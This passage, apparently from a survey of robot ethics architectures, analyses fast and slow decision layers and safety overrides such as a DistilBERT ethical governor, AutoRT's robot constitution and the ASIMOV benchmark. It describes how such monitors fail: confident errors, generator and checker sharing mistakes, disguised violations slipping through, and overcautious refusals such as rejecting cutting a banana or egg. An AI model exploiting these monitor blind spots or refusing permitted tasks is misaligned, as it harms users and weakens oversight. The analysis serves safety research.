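Another option is to start the slow process when particular events occur. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tests this in Doom, a shooting game in which the player looks for the exit of a maze full of enemies. The slow model gives tactical rather than moral advice, but the experiment does test when a fast model should switch to slower reasoning while its surroundings keep changing.

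Every half second, a small, fast model chooses a command, such as attacking, collecting an item, opening a door or exploring, and attaches a probability to each option. A large vision-language model, which can reason about the game's image and text, takes over when one of five triggers fires:

- **Unsure:** the fast model's highest probability is below a threshold three times in a row.
- **Stuck:** the player has barely moved for five seconds, with no enemy in sight.
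- **Blocked:** the player could not carry out three of the last six commands.
- **Loop:** at least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same.
- **Novelty:** the player has reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds.

Bailo first tested the fast models' confidence without time pressure, on 600 questions about which command to give. An answer counted as correct if a program with hand-written rules gave the same one. The large model answered the 30% of questions on which the fast model was least confident. This helped more when the fast model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

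| Fast model | AUROC | Correct alone | Correct with 30% handed over | Gain over handing over 30% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

The large model alone scored 69%. Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the most accurate of these fast models by a small margin, yet sending their least confident answers to the large model helped no more than sending randomly chosen ones. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing a fast model whose confidence will determine when the large model runs.

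The best result is somewhat inflated, because Bailo chose the model and the 30% rate on the same questions he used to measure the gain. When he chose them on half the games and tested them on the other half, the gain was 13 points. It fell to 8 points when he also shuffled the answer options, because some models' confidence depended partly on the order of the options.

He then let the models play 33 three-minute games, and none reached the exit. These are averages over three games for each version, with the typed-decisions version of Laya as the fast model:

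| What happens when a trigger fires | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No triggers, fast model only | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Large model takes over ("unsure" only) | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Large model takes over (the other four) | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Large model takes over (all five) | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed command to explore (all five) | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The last row is a control in which the triggers fire as usual, but the player explores instead of thinking. It covered as much of the map as the best versions with the large model, so most of the gain in coverage came from committing to a plan. The large model's plans led to fewer deaths, but this could be chance, since each version played three games.

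The large model was also slow. With these longer plans, it was busy for 38% to 70% of each game, and the image behind a plan was typically 9 to 29 seconds old by the time the plan started. In nine seconds, a resident walking at 80 cm per second covers about seven metres. The model also repeatedly misjudged closed doors. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, and when closed doors stopped its plans, it attributed the failure to a missing key in 17 of 25 cases and chose to open the door only once.

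### Fast and slow layers in a social robot

MIRIAM, an architecture for assistive robots, starts its slow layer in a similar way. Umbrico, De Benedictis and colleagues built it for a robot that gives people memory and attention exercises (*A Mind-inspired Architecture for Adaptive HRI*, 2022). The slow layer reads a profile that scores each of the user's abilities from 0 (no impairment) to 4 (full impairment), ranks the exercises by how well they match the impairments, and schedules them. It then sends them one at a time to the fast layer, which conducts the conversation.

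In this design the slow layer acts first and plans again only if the fast layer's reports require it. If the user refuses to start an exercise, the slow layer reschedules it. If the exercise fails, for instance because the user makes too many mistakes, the slow layer changes the plan. If all goes well, it continues as planned. The fast layer also scores its confidence that it has understood the user. When the score falls below a threshold, the robot can ask the user to rephrase, and after repeated misunderstandings it can report a failure to the slow layer.

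Umbrico and colleagues tested the slow layer on eight profiles from clinical assessments and found that it recommended different exercises for different impairments. They tested the robot's dialogue with ten healthy people, who each played a word-counting game with it for about six and a half minutes. The robot made about 1.3 errors per session, and the participants gave it an average usability score of 73 out of 100. These sessions measured how fluent the dialogue was, not whether the slow layer changed its plans at the right moments.

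MIRIAM has no moral check. If a designer added one to the slow layer, it would run before each exercise and again after a refusal or a failure. But if a woman finished an exercise in tears, the fast layer might report a success, which would not trigger the check. The fast layer estimates whether her words are positive or negative, so a designer could make a very negative estimate count as a failure, but would have to anticipate this case.

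### Training the fast model on slow verdicts

The slow process can also do most of its work before the robot is deployed. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a deliberative system made of large language models that collects arguments from several moral theories, discards the indefensible ones and weighs the rest. A smaller, faster model is then trained to imitate its verdicts. The deliberative system decides live cases itself only when there is time.

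In one of Yaacov's examples, a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment physically resists essential treatment, endangering himself and others. The robot weighs the harm, his autonomy and the need to keep his trust, then chooses minimal sedation, gentle guidance without force, and reassurance. After training on many such decisions, a fast model might respond the same way immediately.

The fast model could not justify its choices, however. If Mr Johnson's daughter asked why the robot had sedated her father, the slow system would have to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. Yaacov counts this as an advantage, but the reconstruction would give the slow system's reasons for sedation, while the fast model may have chosen it because Mr Johnson resembled an earlier patient. If the slow system would not have chosen sedation, it could not produce an accurate justification.

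Yaacov calls the proposal a "conceptual blueprint rather than a finalized system" and reports no tests. One open question is whether the fast model should learn from the slow system's arguments and weights or directly from descriptions of the situation. Yaacov also suggests a more modest version for narrow jobs, such as surgical triage or drone delivery, where the fast model would meet fewer cases unlike its training data. That seems the better place to start, since nobody yet knows how often the fast model's outputs would differ from the slow system's.

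The blueprint also assumes that the system has recognised a situation as morally significant before it deliberates. Yaacov calls this a "deep methodological gap" in most work on machine ethics. He mentions Diamond's proposal for reflex-like triggers, modelled on emotion and survival, that would start ethical processing, but his own design does not solve the problem.

### When the fast process is confidently wrong

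All these designs can fail when the fast process gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The "unsure" trigger and MIRIAM's threshold both depend on the fast layer's confidence. If a speech recogniser hears "I can't take these" as "I can take these" with high confidence, the robot won't ask the resident to repeat it. A learned weight has a similar weakness because it is a kind of confidence based on past results, so a strategy that has worked for months stays in control when it fails. The trained fast model may answer an unfamiliar case as readily as a familiar one, and then nothing sends it back to the deliberative system.

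*System Switch* provides some evidence of how serious this can be. The base version of Laya had the most informative confidence overall, with an AUROC of 0.89. But when Bailo compared right and wrong answers within the same kind of situation, the figure fell to 0.52, about chance. The model got 98% of the fights right and none of the exits, and it was confident about fights and unsure about exits. Its confidence could therefore be used to identify the kind of situation it handled badly, but not its mistakes in the kind it usually handled well. A care robot with this problem might ask for help whenever a resident cried, but bring pudding to a diabetic without asking.

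Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them impermissible. A discriminator checks the 300 proposals with the lowest confidence and misses one in ten of the violations among them. If 40 of the violations are among those 300, the discriminator stops 36 and 14 get through. If confidence is unrelated to permissibility, only about 15 violations are among the 300, and 36 or 37 get through. Checking every proposal would let five through.

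The other four triggers in *System Switch* do not use confidence. They detect failing actions, so they can miss a harmful action that goes smoothly. A robot bringing painkillers three hours early keeps moving, opens the right doors and completes its errand, so none of the four would fire. These triggers would be more useful outside the bathroom, where a robot that keeps choosing to wait would set off the "loop" trigger within 15 seconds.

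A safer trigger depends on what the robot is about to do. The designer could list hazards, such as medicine, undressing or a closed bathroom door, and send every proposal that involves one to the slow process, however confident the fast process is. This works only for listed hazards that the robot recognises. A separate model could instead estimate the risk of each action and trigger an override when the risk exceeds a fixed threshold, as in a 2026 study of robot arms. That model can also be confident and wrong.

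Many rules need no trigger. Looking up whether a dose is due takes a small fraction of a second, so the robot can do it before every errand and save its triggers for slower work such as simulation or long reasoning. The slow process could also review a random sample of the confident decisions each night. If a robot made 400 such decisions a day, a 5% sample would contain 600 in a month. If 1% of the confident decisions were violations, the sample would include about six violations. The review would come too late for the residents concerned, but the staff would learn roughly how often the robot is confidently wrong, which they could not learn from its confidence alone.

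## A learned risk score as the override: a 2026 robot-arm study

Most of the discriminators described so far apply rules that a person wrote. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, preprint, March 2026) replaces nearly all such rules with a trained model. The override is for robot arms that work near people. A small language model takes a written description of the task and estimates how likely the task is to be unsafe. A formula turns this estimate into a risk score, and if the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

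The researchers call the design neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules. They cite Winfield and Vanderelst's ethical layer as a forerunner, but unlike that layer, their program does not simulate outcomes. It also has no list of prohibitions like the one in Arkin's ethical governor, and its only explicit rule is the threshold. The override is a gate whose discriminator is a quick trained model, the kind that other designs use as the generator.

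### From a sentence to a score

The language model is DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The researchers trained it on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a data set that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) published with *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Each example is a first-person story labeled for whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Crowd workers wrote the short stories, and the long ones come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only stories on which people largely agreed. The labels assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

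For each task description, the trained model gives a probability p that the task is unsafe and a probability 1 − p that it is acceptable. The risk score is

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V,

where U is the uncertainty (1 minus the larger of the two probabilities) and V is the variance of the two probabilities. The arm does the task if R is below the threshold τ and otherwise moves to the safe pose. The preprint gives no value for τ.

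The score looks as if it weighs three different things, but with only two classes, p determines both U and V.

| Unsafe probability p | 0.6p | 0.2U | 0.2V | Risk score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.700 |

These figures use the sample variance, V = 2(p − ½)². The population variance is half as large and cannot produce a score above 0.65, but the researchers report scores of up to about 0.67.

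The score rises with the unsafe probability p everywhere, not just at these five points. Below p = ½, U equals p, so R = 0.8p + 0.4(p − ½)². Above it, U equals 1 − p, so R = 0.2 + 0.4p + 0.4(p − ½)². Each expression has a slope of at least 0.4 over its range.

Any threshold on the score is therefore equivalent to a threshold on p. Setting τ to 0.4 stops every task with an unsafe probability of at least 50%, and setting it to 0.5 stops those at about 71% or more. Two tasks with the same p always have the same uncertainty, so the uncertainty term can't make the arm treat one more cautiously than the other. The variance term works against being more careful when the model is unsure, because the variance is largest when the model is most certain. With a third class, such as "unclear", the extra terms could distinguish between tasks with the same p.

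The risk scores clustered around 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.65 to 0.70, which the researchers took as a sign that the governor can separate routine tasks from dangerous ones. But the formula gives those scores when p is below about 11% or above about 94%, so the clusters show only that the model is usually confident.

### What the errors were counted on

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut report these counts:

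| Correct label | Model's verdict: acceptable | Model's verdict: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 (false alarms) |
| Unsafe | 419 (missed violations) | 866 |

The model was right in 2,039 of 2,782 cases, or 73%. Labeling every case acceptable would have been right 54% of the time. The model missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%).

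The preprint describes these cases as robot tasks, but they are almost certainly stories from ETHICS. The researchers held back 20% of their data for validation, and 2,782 is exactly 20% of the 13,910 commonsense training stories from Hendrycks and colleagues. Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues (2025) also set aside 20% of these stories in *Ethic-BERT* and got 2,782. So the error rates measure how well the model judges what people do to each other in everyday life.

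The researchers also tried the governor on descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks, with various hazards and people at various distances. They report that tasks with potential for physical harm consistently got high scores and triggered the safe pose, but they don't say how many tasks there were or how often the override was wrong. They had not yet tested it on a real arm.

A text description can also leave out what makes a task dangerous. "Pass the cup to the worker" doesn't mention that the coffee is scalding or that the worker is looking the other way. The researchers accept this and intend the governor to work alongside safety controllers that use sensors. They plan to add vision and proximity sensing.

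The loss is a measure of error that is highest for confident mistakes. During training, it fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training stories but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation stories. A model that answered "50%" every time would have a loss of 0.69, so by the end this model did worse than that on the validation stories, most likely because many of its mistakes were confident. The preprint doesn't say which stage of training the counts come from.

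The researchers attribute the rise to overfitting, where the model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. They also say it is consistent with a conservative safety filter, which is hard to accept because such a filter would allow many false alarms in order to miss very few violations, and this one misses a third of them. Lowering the threshold would catch more violations, but few of those that the model confidently classifies as acceptable.

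Anyone can understand the rule "stop if the score reaches τ", but that doesn't help them predict the score. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a BERT model a sentence in which the narrator advises a woman called Lauren to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model put the probability that this was clearly wrong at 55%, but at only 46% when they changed the name to Ruth. If τ were 0.5, a governor using that model would block the first version and allow the second.

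### One override in seven

To see what such error rates would mean in use, suppose that 5% of a robot's proposals are impermissible. This is an illustration that borrows the study's rates. The 5% is invented, and nobody has measured the rates on real robot tasks. For every 1,000 proposals, the result would be:

| Proposals | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impermissible | 34 | 16 | 50 |
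| Permissible | 206 | 744 | 950 |

In this example, about 1.6% of all proposals are unsafe and get through, and about 21% are safe and get blocked. The robot stops 240 times per 1,000 proposals, and only 34 of those stops, or one in seven, are correct. In the study's own data, 73% of the cases that the model flagged were unsafe. That share is higher because nearly half of all cases in the study's data were unsafe, compared with one proposal in twenty here.

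By the earlier formula, reliability is 1 − 0.016 − 0.206, or about 78%. Without the discriminator it would be 95%, because the generator is right that often by itself. The override still prevents two-thirds of the violations, but it makes about six needless stops for each one it prevents. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the arm is holding a blade near someone's hand, but if it is handing out cups, the staff will probably switch the override off within a week.

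### Better classifiers exist

An accuracy of 73% is well below what other models achieve on this kind of story. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues got 86.5% on the ordinary test set with BERT-base, a close relative of DistilBERT. Part of the gap may be due to chance variation between training runs. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) reports 18 training runs of a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on ETHICS. The best run scored 91.8% on the commonsense test, but the average was 79%, and the worst runs did no better than guessing.

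Recent general-purpose models do even better, without being trained specifically on the ETHICS labels. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of prompting four models on short commonsense stories. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had people relabel 100 selected stories and compared the models' verdicts with the majority. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used small open models and a method that searches for the most mutually consistent set of labels without learning from human ones.

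| Model | Score on commonsense stories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | Thomas and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | Thomas and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% | Thomas and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | Machidon and colleagues |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 93% | Machidon and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | Machidon and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | Alizadeh and colleagues |
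| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | Alizadeh and colleagues |

The three studies used different samples, so small differences between rows mean little. The scores from Thomas and colleagues are for each model's best prompt, so they are slightly high. The stories have been public since 2020, and some of these models may have been trained on them. Scores in the mid-90s are probably near the ceiling. When Hendrycks and colleagues had people in India relabel the test set, the majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time, and some of the mismatches were probably due to misread idioms.

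A better classifier helps a great deal, though less than one might expect. Suppose it misjudges about 6% of permissible proposals and 6% of impermissible ones. Only three of the 50 impermissible proposals now get through, but it also blocks 57 of the 950 permissible ones. More than half of its stops are therefore still mistakes, and overall reliability is 94%, slightly lower than with no override. When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate must be very low before people will take the classifier's stops seriously.

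### When both components make the same mistake

Both calculations underestimate missed violations because they apply the discriminator's miss rate on a test set to the generator's bad proposals. A competent generator seldom suggests something as obviously bad as stabbing someone. Most of its bad proposals will look harmless, and a discriminator working from the same text is likely to pass them.

Suppose the discriminator misses 10% of obvious violations and 90% of disguised ones. If 28% of the violations in the test set are disguised, it misses about a third overall, as in the study. But if 30 of the generator's 50 bad proposals are disguised, the discriminator lets through 27 of those and two of the other 20. That makes 29, instead of the 16 expected from the overall miss rate, although neither component has changed. Improving the generator may also help less than the formula suggests, because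 it lowers p but leaves the violations that are hard to catch, which raises m.

ETHICS offers some evidence that models find the same moral stories difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second test set, the Hard Test, from the stories on which two small models (one of them DistilBERT) had done worst. Other models also did much worse on these stories. BERT-base fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, and RoBERTa-large from 90.4% to 63.4%. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, fell from 73.3% to 66.0%. Some of these stories may be hard for anyone, but even then, a discriminator that struggles with the same stories as the generator is a poor safeguard.

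Choosing a discriminator from a different company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. When the researchers used one model to grade another, it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

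*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much the same among models that judge which of two responses is better. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. A small specialised classifier may also share errors with a large model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a small decision model called Jev. None of these three studies involved robots, so it is unknown how strongly the mistakes of a robot's generator and discriminator would overlap.

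Models also resemble each other in the reasons they give. Machidon and colleagues had people and models select the moral principles, such as harm or dishonesty, behind each verdict of "wrong". They measured overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. Overlap averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. Although a stated reason may not be the one that produced the verdict, a second model is probably a less independent check on the first than a person would be.

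A designer can do more by giving the discriminator different information. If a sensor measures ten centimetres between the blade and a hand, a harmless-sounding task description will not change that reading. The sensor can still fail, for instance if its lens is dirty, but such failures have little to do with how the task is worded.

The designer should also measure the miss rate on proposals from the robot's own generator, which takes a lot of labelling. If 5% of proposals are violations, people have to label 1,000 proposals to find about 50. Even then, a measured miss rate of 33% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

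## Written rules for robots run by large AI models

A designer can write the discriminator's rules in ordinary English and have a large AI model apply them, instead of training a classifier on labelled examples. Until recently, robots could not use such rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists' 2009 objection to Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models can now apply rules written in English, but they can only check decisions they can read, and some new robots don't put their decisions into a readable form.

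### A slow planner and a fast controller

Many current robots divide the work between two models. A slower one reads the instruction and makes a plan, and a faster one turns the plan and the camera images into movement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by Grid Robotics, calls the slow layer System 2, after the psychologists' term. By its definition, System 2 decides both how to proceed (for example, which skill to use next or whether to ask, retry or stop) and whether the last step worked. If someone asks for the red cup, System 2 might plan to find it, grasp it, carry it and put it down. After the grasp, it checks the camera to see whether the hand is holding the cup.

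Below it, System 1 supplies skills such as grasping and navigation, and System 0 keeps the body stable and within its mechanical limits.

In these robots, the slow layer is mostly part of the generator, because it proposes what the robot should do. When it checks a result, it checks whether the cup reached the table, not whether the robot should have brought it. The survey does say that System 2 should recognise hazards and refuse dangerous requests. But the survey also calls for a check outside the model before each action, which would be a gate, and a fast event monitor that can stop the body without waiting for System 2, which would be an interrupter.

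System 0 typically runs 50 to 1,000 times a second, and the movement skills in System 1 update about 5 to 200 times a second. A leading general-purpose model in the System 2 role takes several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. A large language model can therefore check the plan, but checks on individual movements have to be much simpler.

### What a check can read

The slow layer can pass its decisions down in several forms, and some are easier to check than others. The examples here are invented.

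| What the slow layer passes down | Example | What a rule check can read |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a named skill | "Grasp the painkillers" | The action and the object |
| A program | Code to find the box, grasp it and carry it to the bed | The actions the code may take |
| A target for the body | Move the hand to a point on the shelf | Where the hand will go, but not why |
| Numerical codes | A long list of numbers | Nothing |

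Helix, from the robot maker Figure AI, and GR00T N1, from Nvidia, belong in the last row. In both, the upper model gives the lower one a *latent representation*, a set of numbers that the lower model has learned to use but that has no agreed meaning outside the system. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* concludes that their high-level decisions "cannot be read from the interface", so it doesn't count the upper model as System 2 unless experiments that replace that model show that it makes such decisions. Another model, π0.5, produces an explicit subtask and then the movements for it, so a rule check could stop it before it produces the movements.

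A check on a robot like Helix could still read the person's request, and separate software could limit the arm's speed, but both could miss a broken rule. Suppose a resident says, "Tidy my shelf," and the robot slowly clears the shelf and puts her painkillers on the bedside table, within her reach. No rule forbids tidying, and the arm stays under its speed limit. The step that breaks the medicine rule appears only in the numbers that pass between the two models. A designer could train a third model to translate those numbers into words, but the check would then depend on the accuracy of the translation. For a robot that handles medicine, a readable plan seems worth having even if it makes the robot slower.

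A readable plan can still lead to an unsafe movement. The check may correctly approve "put the cup down", but the fast model may then put the cup on someone's hand.

### AutoRT's constitution

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tried written rules on robots that were collecting training data. Over seven months, 53 robots, each with one arm on a mobile base, made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings. When a robot reached some objects, one model described the camera image in words, and a language model listed tasks the robot might try. A language model given a second prompt then either assigned each task to a method, such as remote control by a person, or rejected it and gave a reason.

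Ahn and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and called them a robot constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers using written principles. Some of the rules adapt Asimov's laws. Others require the robot to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Still others describe its physical limits, such as having only one arm. Both prompts contain the constitution, so it influences the generator's proposals and serves as the discriminator's rules.

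To test the rules, the researchers set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks, one of which was written to encourage unsafe proposals. The table shows what share of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible.

| Filter | Proposals encouraged to be unsafe | Proposals without rules | Proposals with the constitution |
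|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Language model without rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| Language model with the constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

The second row shows that having a language model recheck the list did little by itself. The filter rejected 11% to 29% of the unsuitable tasks without the rules and 67% to 94% with them.

The filter did worst with the best generator, the one whose prompt included the constitution. It caught 67% of that generator's unsuitable tasks, compared with 85% when the first prompt had no rules and 94% when it encouraged unsuitable tasks. When both prompts contain the same rules, the generator and the filter may miss the same problems. The 67% is a rough figure because it comes from only 15 unsuitable tasks, but the filter did no better in ordinary use. It rejected 17 (55%) of the 31 unsuitable tasks among the 259 that the system proposed in 64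 real scenes.

It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so most of its rejections were false alarms. Ahn and colleagues consider it better to reject too many tasks than too few. That makes sense for a robot that can pick another task from its list, but another task is no substitute when a resident has asked for her glasses. The 14 unsuitable tasks that got through were all meant for remote control, where the researchers had asked for a wide variety of tasks, and the human operators, who were the final check, refused to do them. Each supervisor watched three to five mobile robots, and few nursing homes could spare anyone for that.

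### Rules generated from pictures

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used models to write the rules. Their process starts with an ordinary picture from a camera on a robot or a person. A model that handles both images and text generates a description of a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then generates several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. For a picture with an added chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

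This produces thousands of overlapping rules, so a merging program adds a rule to the constitution only if it covers something new and doesn't create an ethical conflict. Another program amends the rules by having a language model generate a case where a rule gives the wrong result, then revise the rule to deal with that case. It can repeat this many times. For instance, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended version allows for minimising harm.

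The researchers tested 339 constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark they built from altered pictures, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, such as telling a robot chef to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model labels the instruction as violating the constitution or not, and the score is how often that label matches people's judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable.

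The best constitution scored 84.3%, but that figure is the average of two tests. One was a normal test. In the other, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow its constitution, which shows how much of the guidance comes from the rules and how much from the model's own judgment. These are some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal test | Good and bad reversed |
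|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two rules called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended 5 times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

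In the normal test, the model scored only four points higher with the best constitution than with none. That comparison isn't quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to say whether the instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question. Two short rules did slightly better than 128 long ones. Some constitutions lowered the model's score, and amending improved results for the 32 rules but worsened them for Asimov's laws.

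The long constitutions did much better when good and bad were reversed. A specific rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on the model's idea of goodness. It is also easier for people to predict, since a nurse can see the fence but not what a model thinks a good person would do. But the winning constitution is about as long as a short novel, so hardly anyone will read it, and the model has to process all of it at each check, which adds delay. Sermanet and colleagues suggest shorter alternatives, including a 12,545-character set of 32 rules inspired by science fiction, which averages 82.3% over the two tests.

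The gains were similar on the questions from injury reports. With six generated rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 89.7% to 94.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6% to 93.2%. That part of the benchmark has 163 human labels, so a gain of five points is only about eight answers. The scores also combine missed violations with false alarms, and a nursing home would need to know the two rates separately.

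The researchers also had the model check instructions live in video calls. It allowed a knife to be used on a banana, but when a hand lay on the board instead, it rejected the cut because of a rule against harming living things. In another example, it refused to allow a banana to be cut because a rule protected fragile objects, and it refused to allow an egg to be cut because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana refusal a lack of common sense, but they don't count the egg refusal as a failure, since people disagree about eating animals.

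In these tests the model only answered questions. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check both the main model's instructions to the robot's body and its replies to the user. Unlike the moral check in DIARC, it would cover speech, but Sermanet and colleagues had not built the full system.

Newer test sets come closer to measuring what a robot does. ASIMOV-2.0 (2025) includes videos for which a model must predict when to intervene. ASIMOV-Agentic, which the Gemini Robotics team published in 2026, tests whether a model stays within the robot's reach and payload limits, and whether it stops or continues at the right time. Such tests are needed because, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a model that has learned to refuse in text carries this over only partly to its actions.

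### A rule check for software agents

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, apply dual-process theory to software agents, in which a language model takes actions such as placing orders. Before each important action, the agent goes through four stages:

1. It states what it intends to do.
2. It retrieves the rules that apply.
3. It reasons in writing about whether they permit the action.
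4. It proceeds, revises the action and checks again, or passes the decision to a person.

Bandara and colleagues compare the first stage to System 1 and the check to System 2, but the same language model does both. The rules come in four layers: rules for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent, and temporary rules for special circumstances. An action must satisfy every layer, and if two rules conflict, the one from the more general layer takes precedence.

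They tested this on software that manages supplies for supermarkets. There were four scenarios, each with ten differently worded inputs.

| Scenario | Right decision | Correct | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s |
| Place a $45,000 order | Ask a person | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Choose a verified one | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Ask a person | 10 of 10 | 0.6 s |

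Bandara and colleagues emphasise that all 19 of the agent's requests for human approval were justified. But it should have made 20. In the case it missed, the order was more than four times the $10,000 limit. The agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict but still made the wrong decision. The researchers attribute both errors to ambiguous wording in the input. One line of code comparing the price with the limit would have given the same answer for all ten wordings.

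They also claim that an agent complies more consistently when it reasons about the rules itself than when an external filter enforces them. The experiment can't support this, because they report no compliance results for a version with an external filter or for one without rules. They recommend adding a deterministic check as a second safeguard where an application needs certainty.

A care robot could use much of this design. "Pass the decision to a person" would mean calling the nurse, and a temporary rule might keep the robot out of certain rooms during a flu outbreak. But a robot often has to get its facts from a camera, while the supermarket agent reads the price of an order from a record.

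### Ranked norms in a sequence of actions

A robot can also break a rule through a series of steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's behaviour from start to finish. The benchmark has 98 problems based on the trolley dilemma. In each, a simulated robot moves around a grid towards a goal and can pull levers or push people, animals or other robots on the way.

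The designer ranks the norms in what the researchers call a *morality chain*. Each norm gets a score M between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance, and the overall score is a weighted average. A norm's weight is

(1 + the sum of all lower weights) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that should matter. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher one has a weight of (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200, so a one-point improvement in it, from 0.50 to 0.51 for example, counts for more than anything the lower norm can contribute.

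In one problem, a trolley will kill five people if the robot does nothing. The robot can pull a lever, which kills three others instead, or push one person onto the track, which saves the five. The two norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing them and to minimise deaths. For the second, M is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. From the formula, the scores under the two possible rankings are:

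| Robot's choice | Deaths | Score if "don't push" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When "don't push" is the top-ranked norm, doing nothing scores almost as well as pulling the lever, although two more people die. The formula ranks the choices correctly, but a choice can get a high total score despite failing badly on a lower-ranked norm. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore check the score for each norm as well as the total.

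Rosen and colleagues used it to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One method, PPO, received rewards only for the task, mainly for reaching the goal. A second version of PPO subtracted a penalty for moral violations from the reward. Two other methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, were designed to maximise the reward while keeping the moral penalty below a limit.

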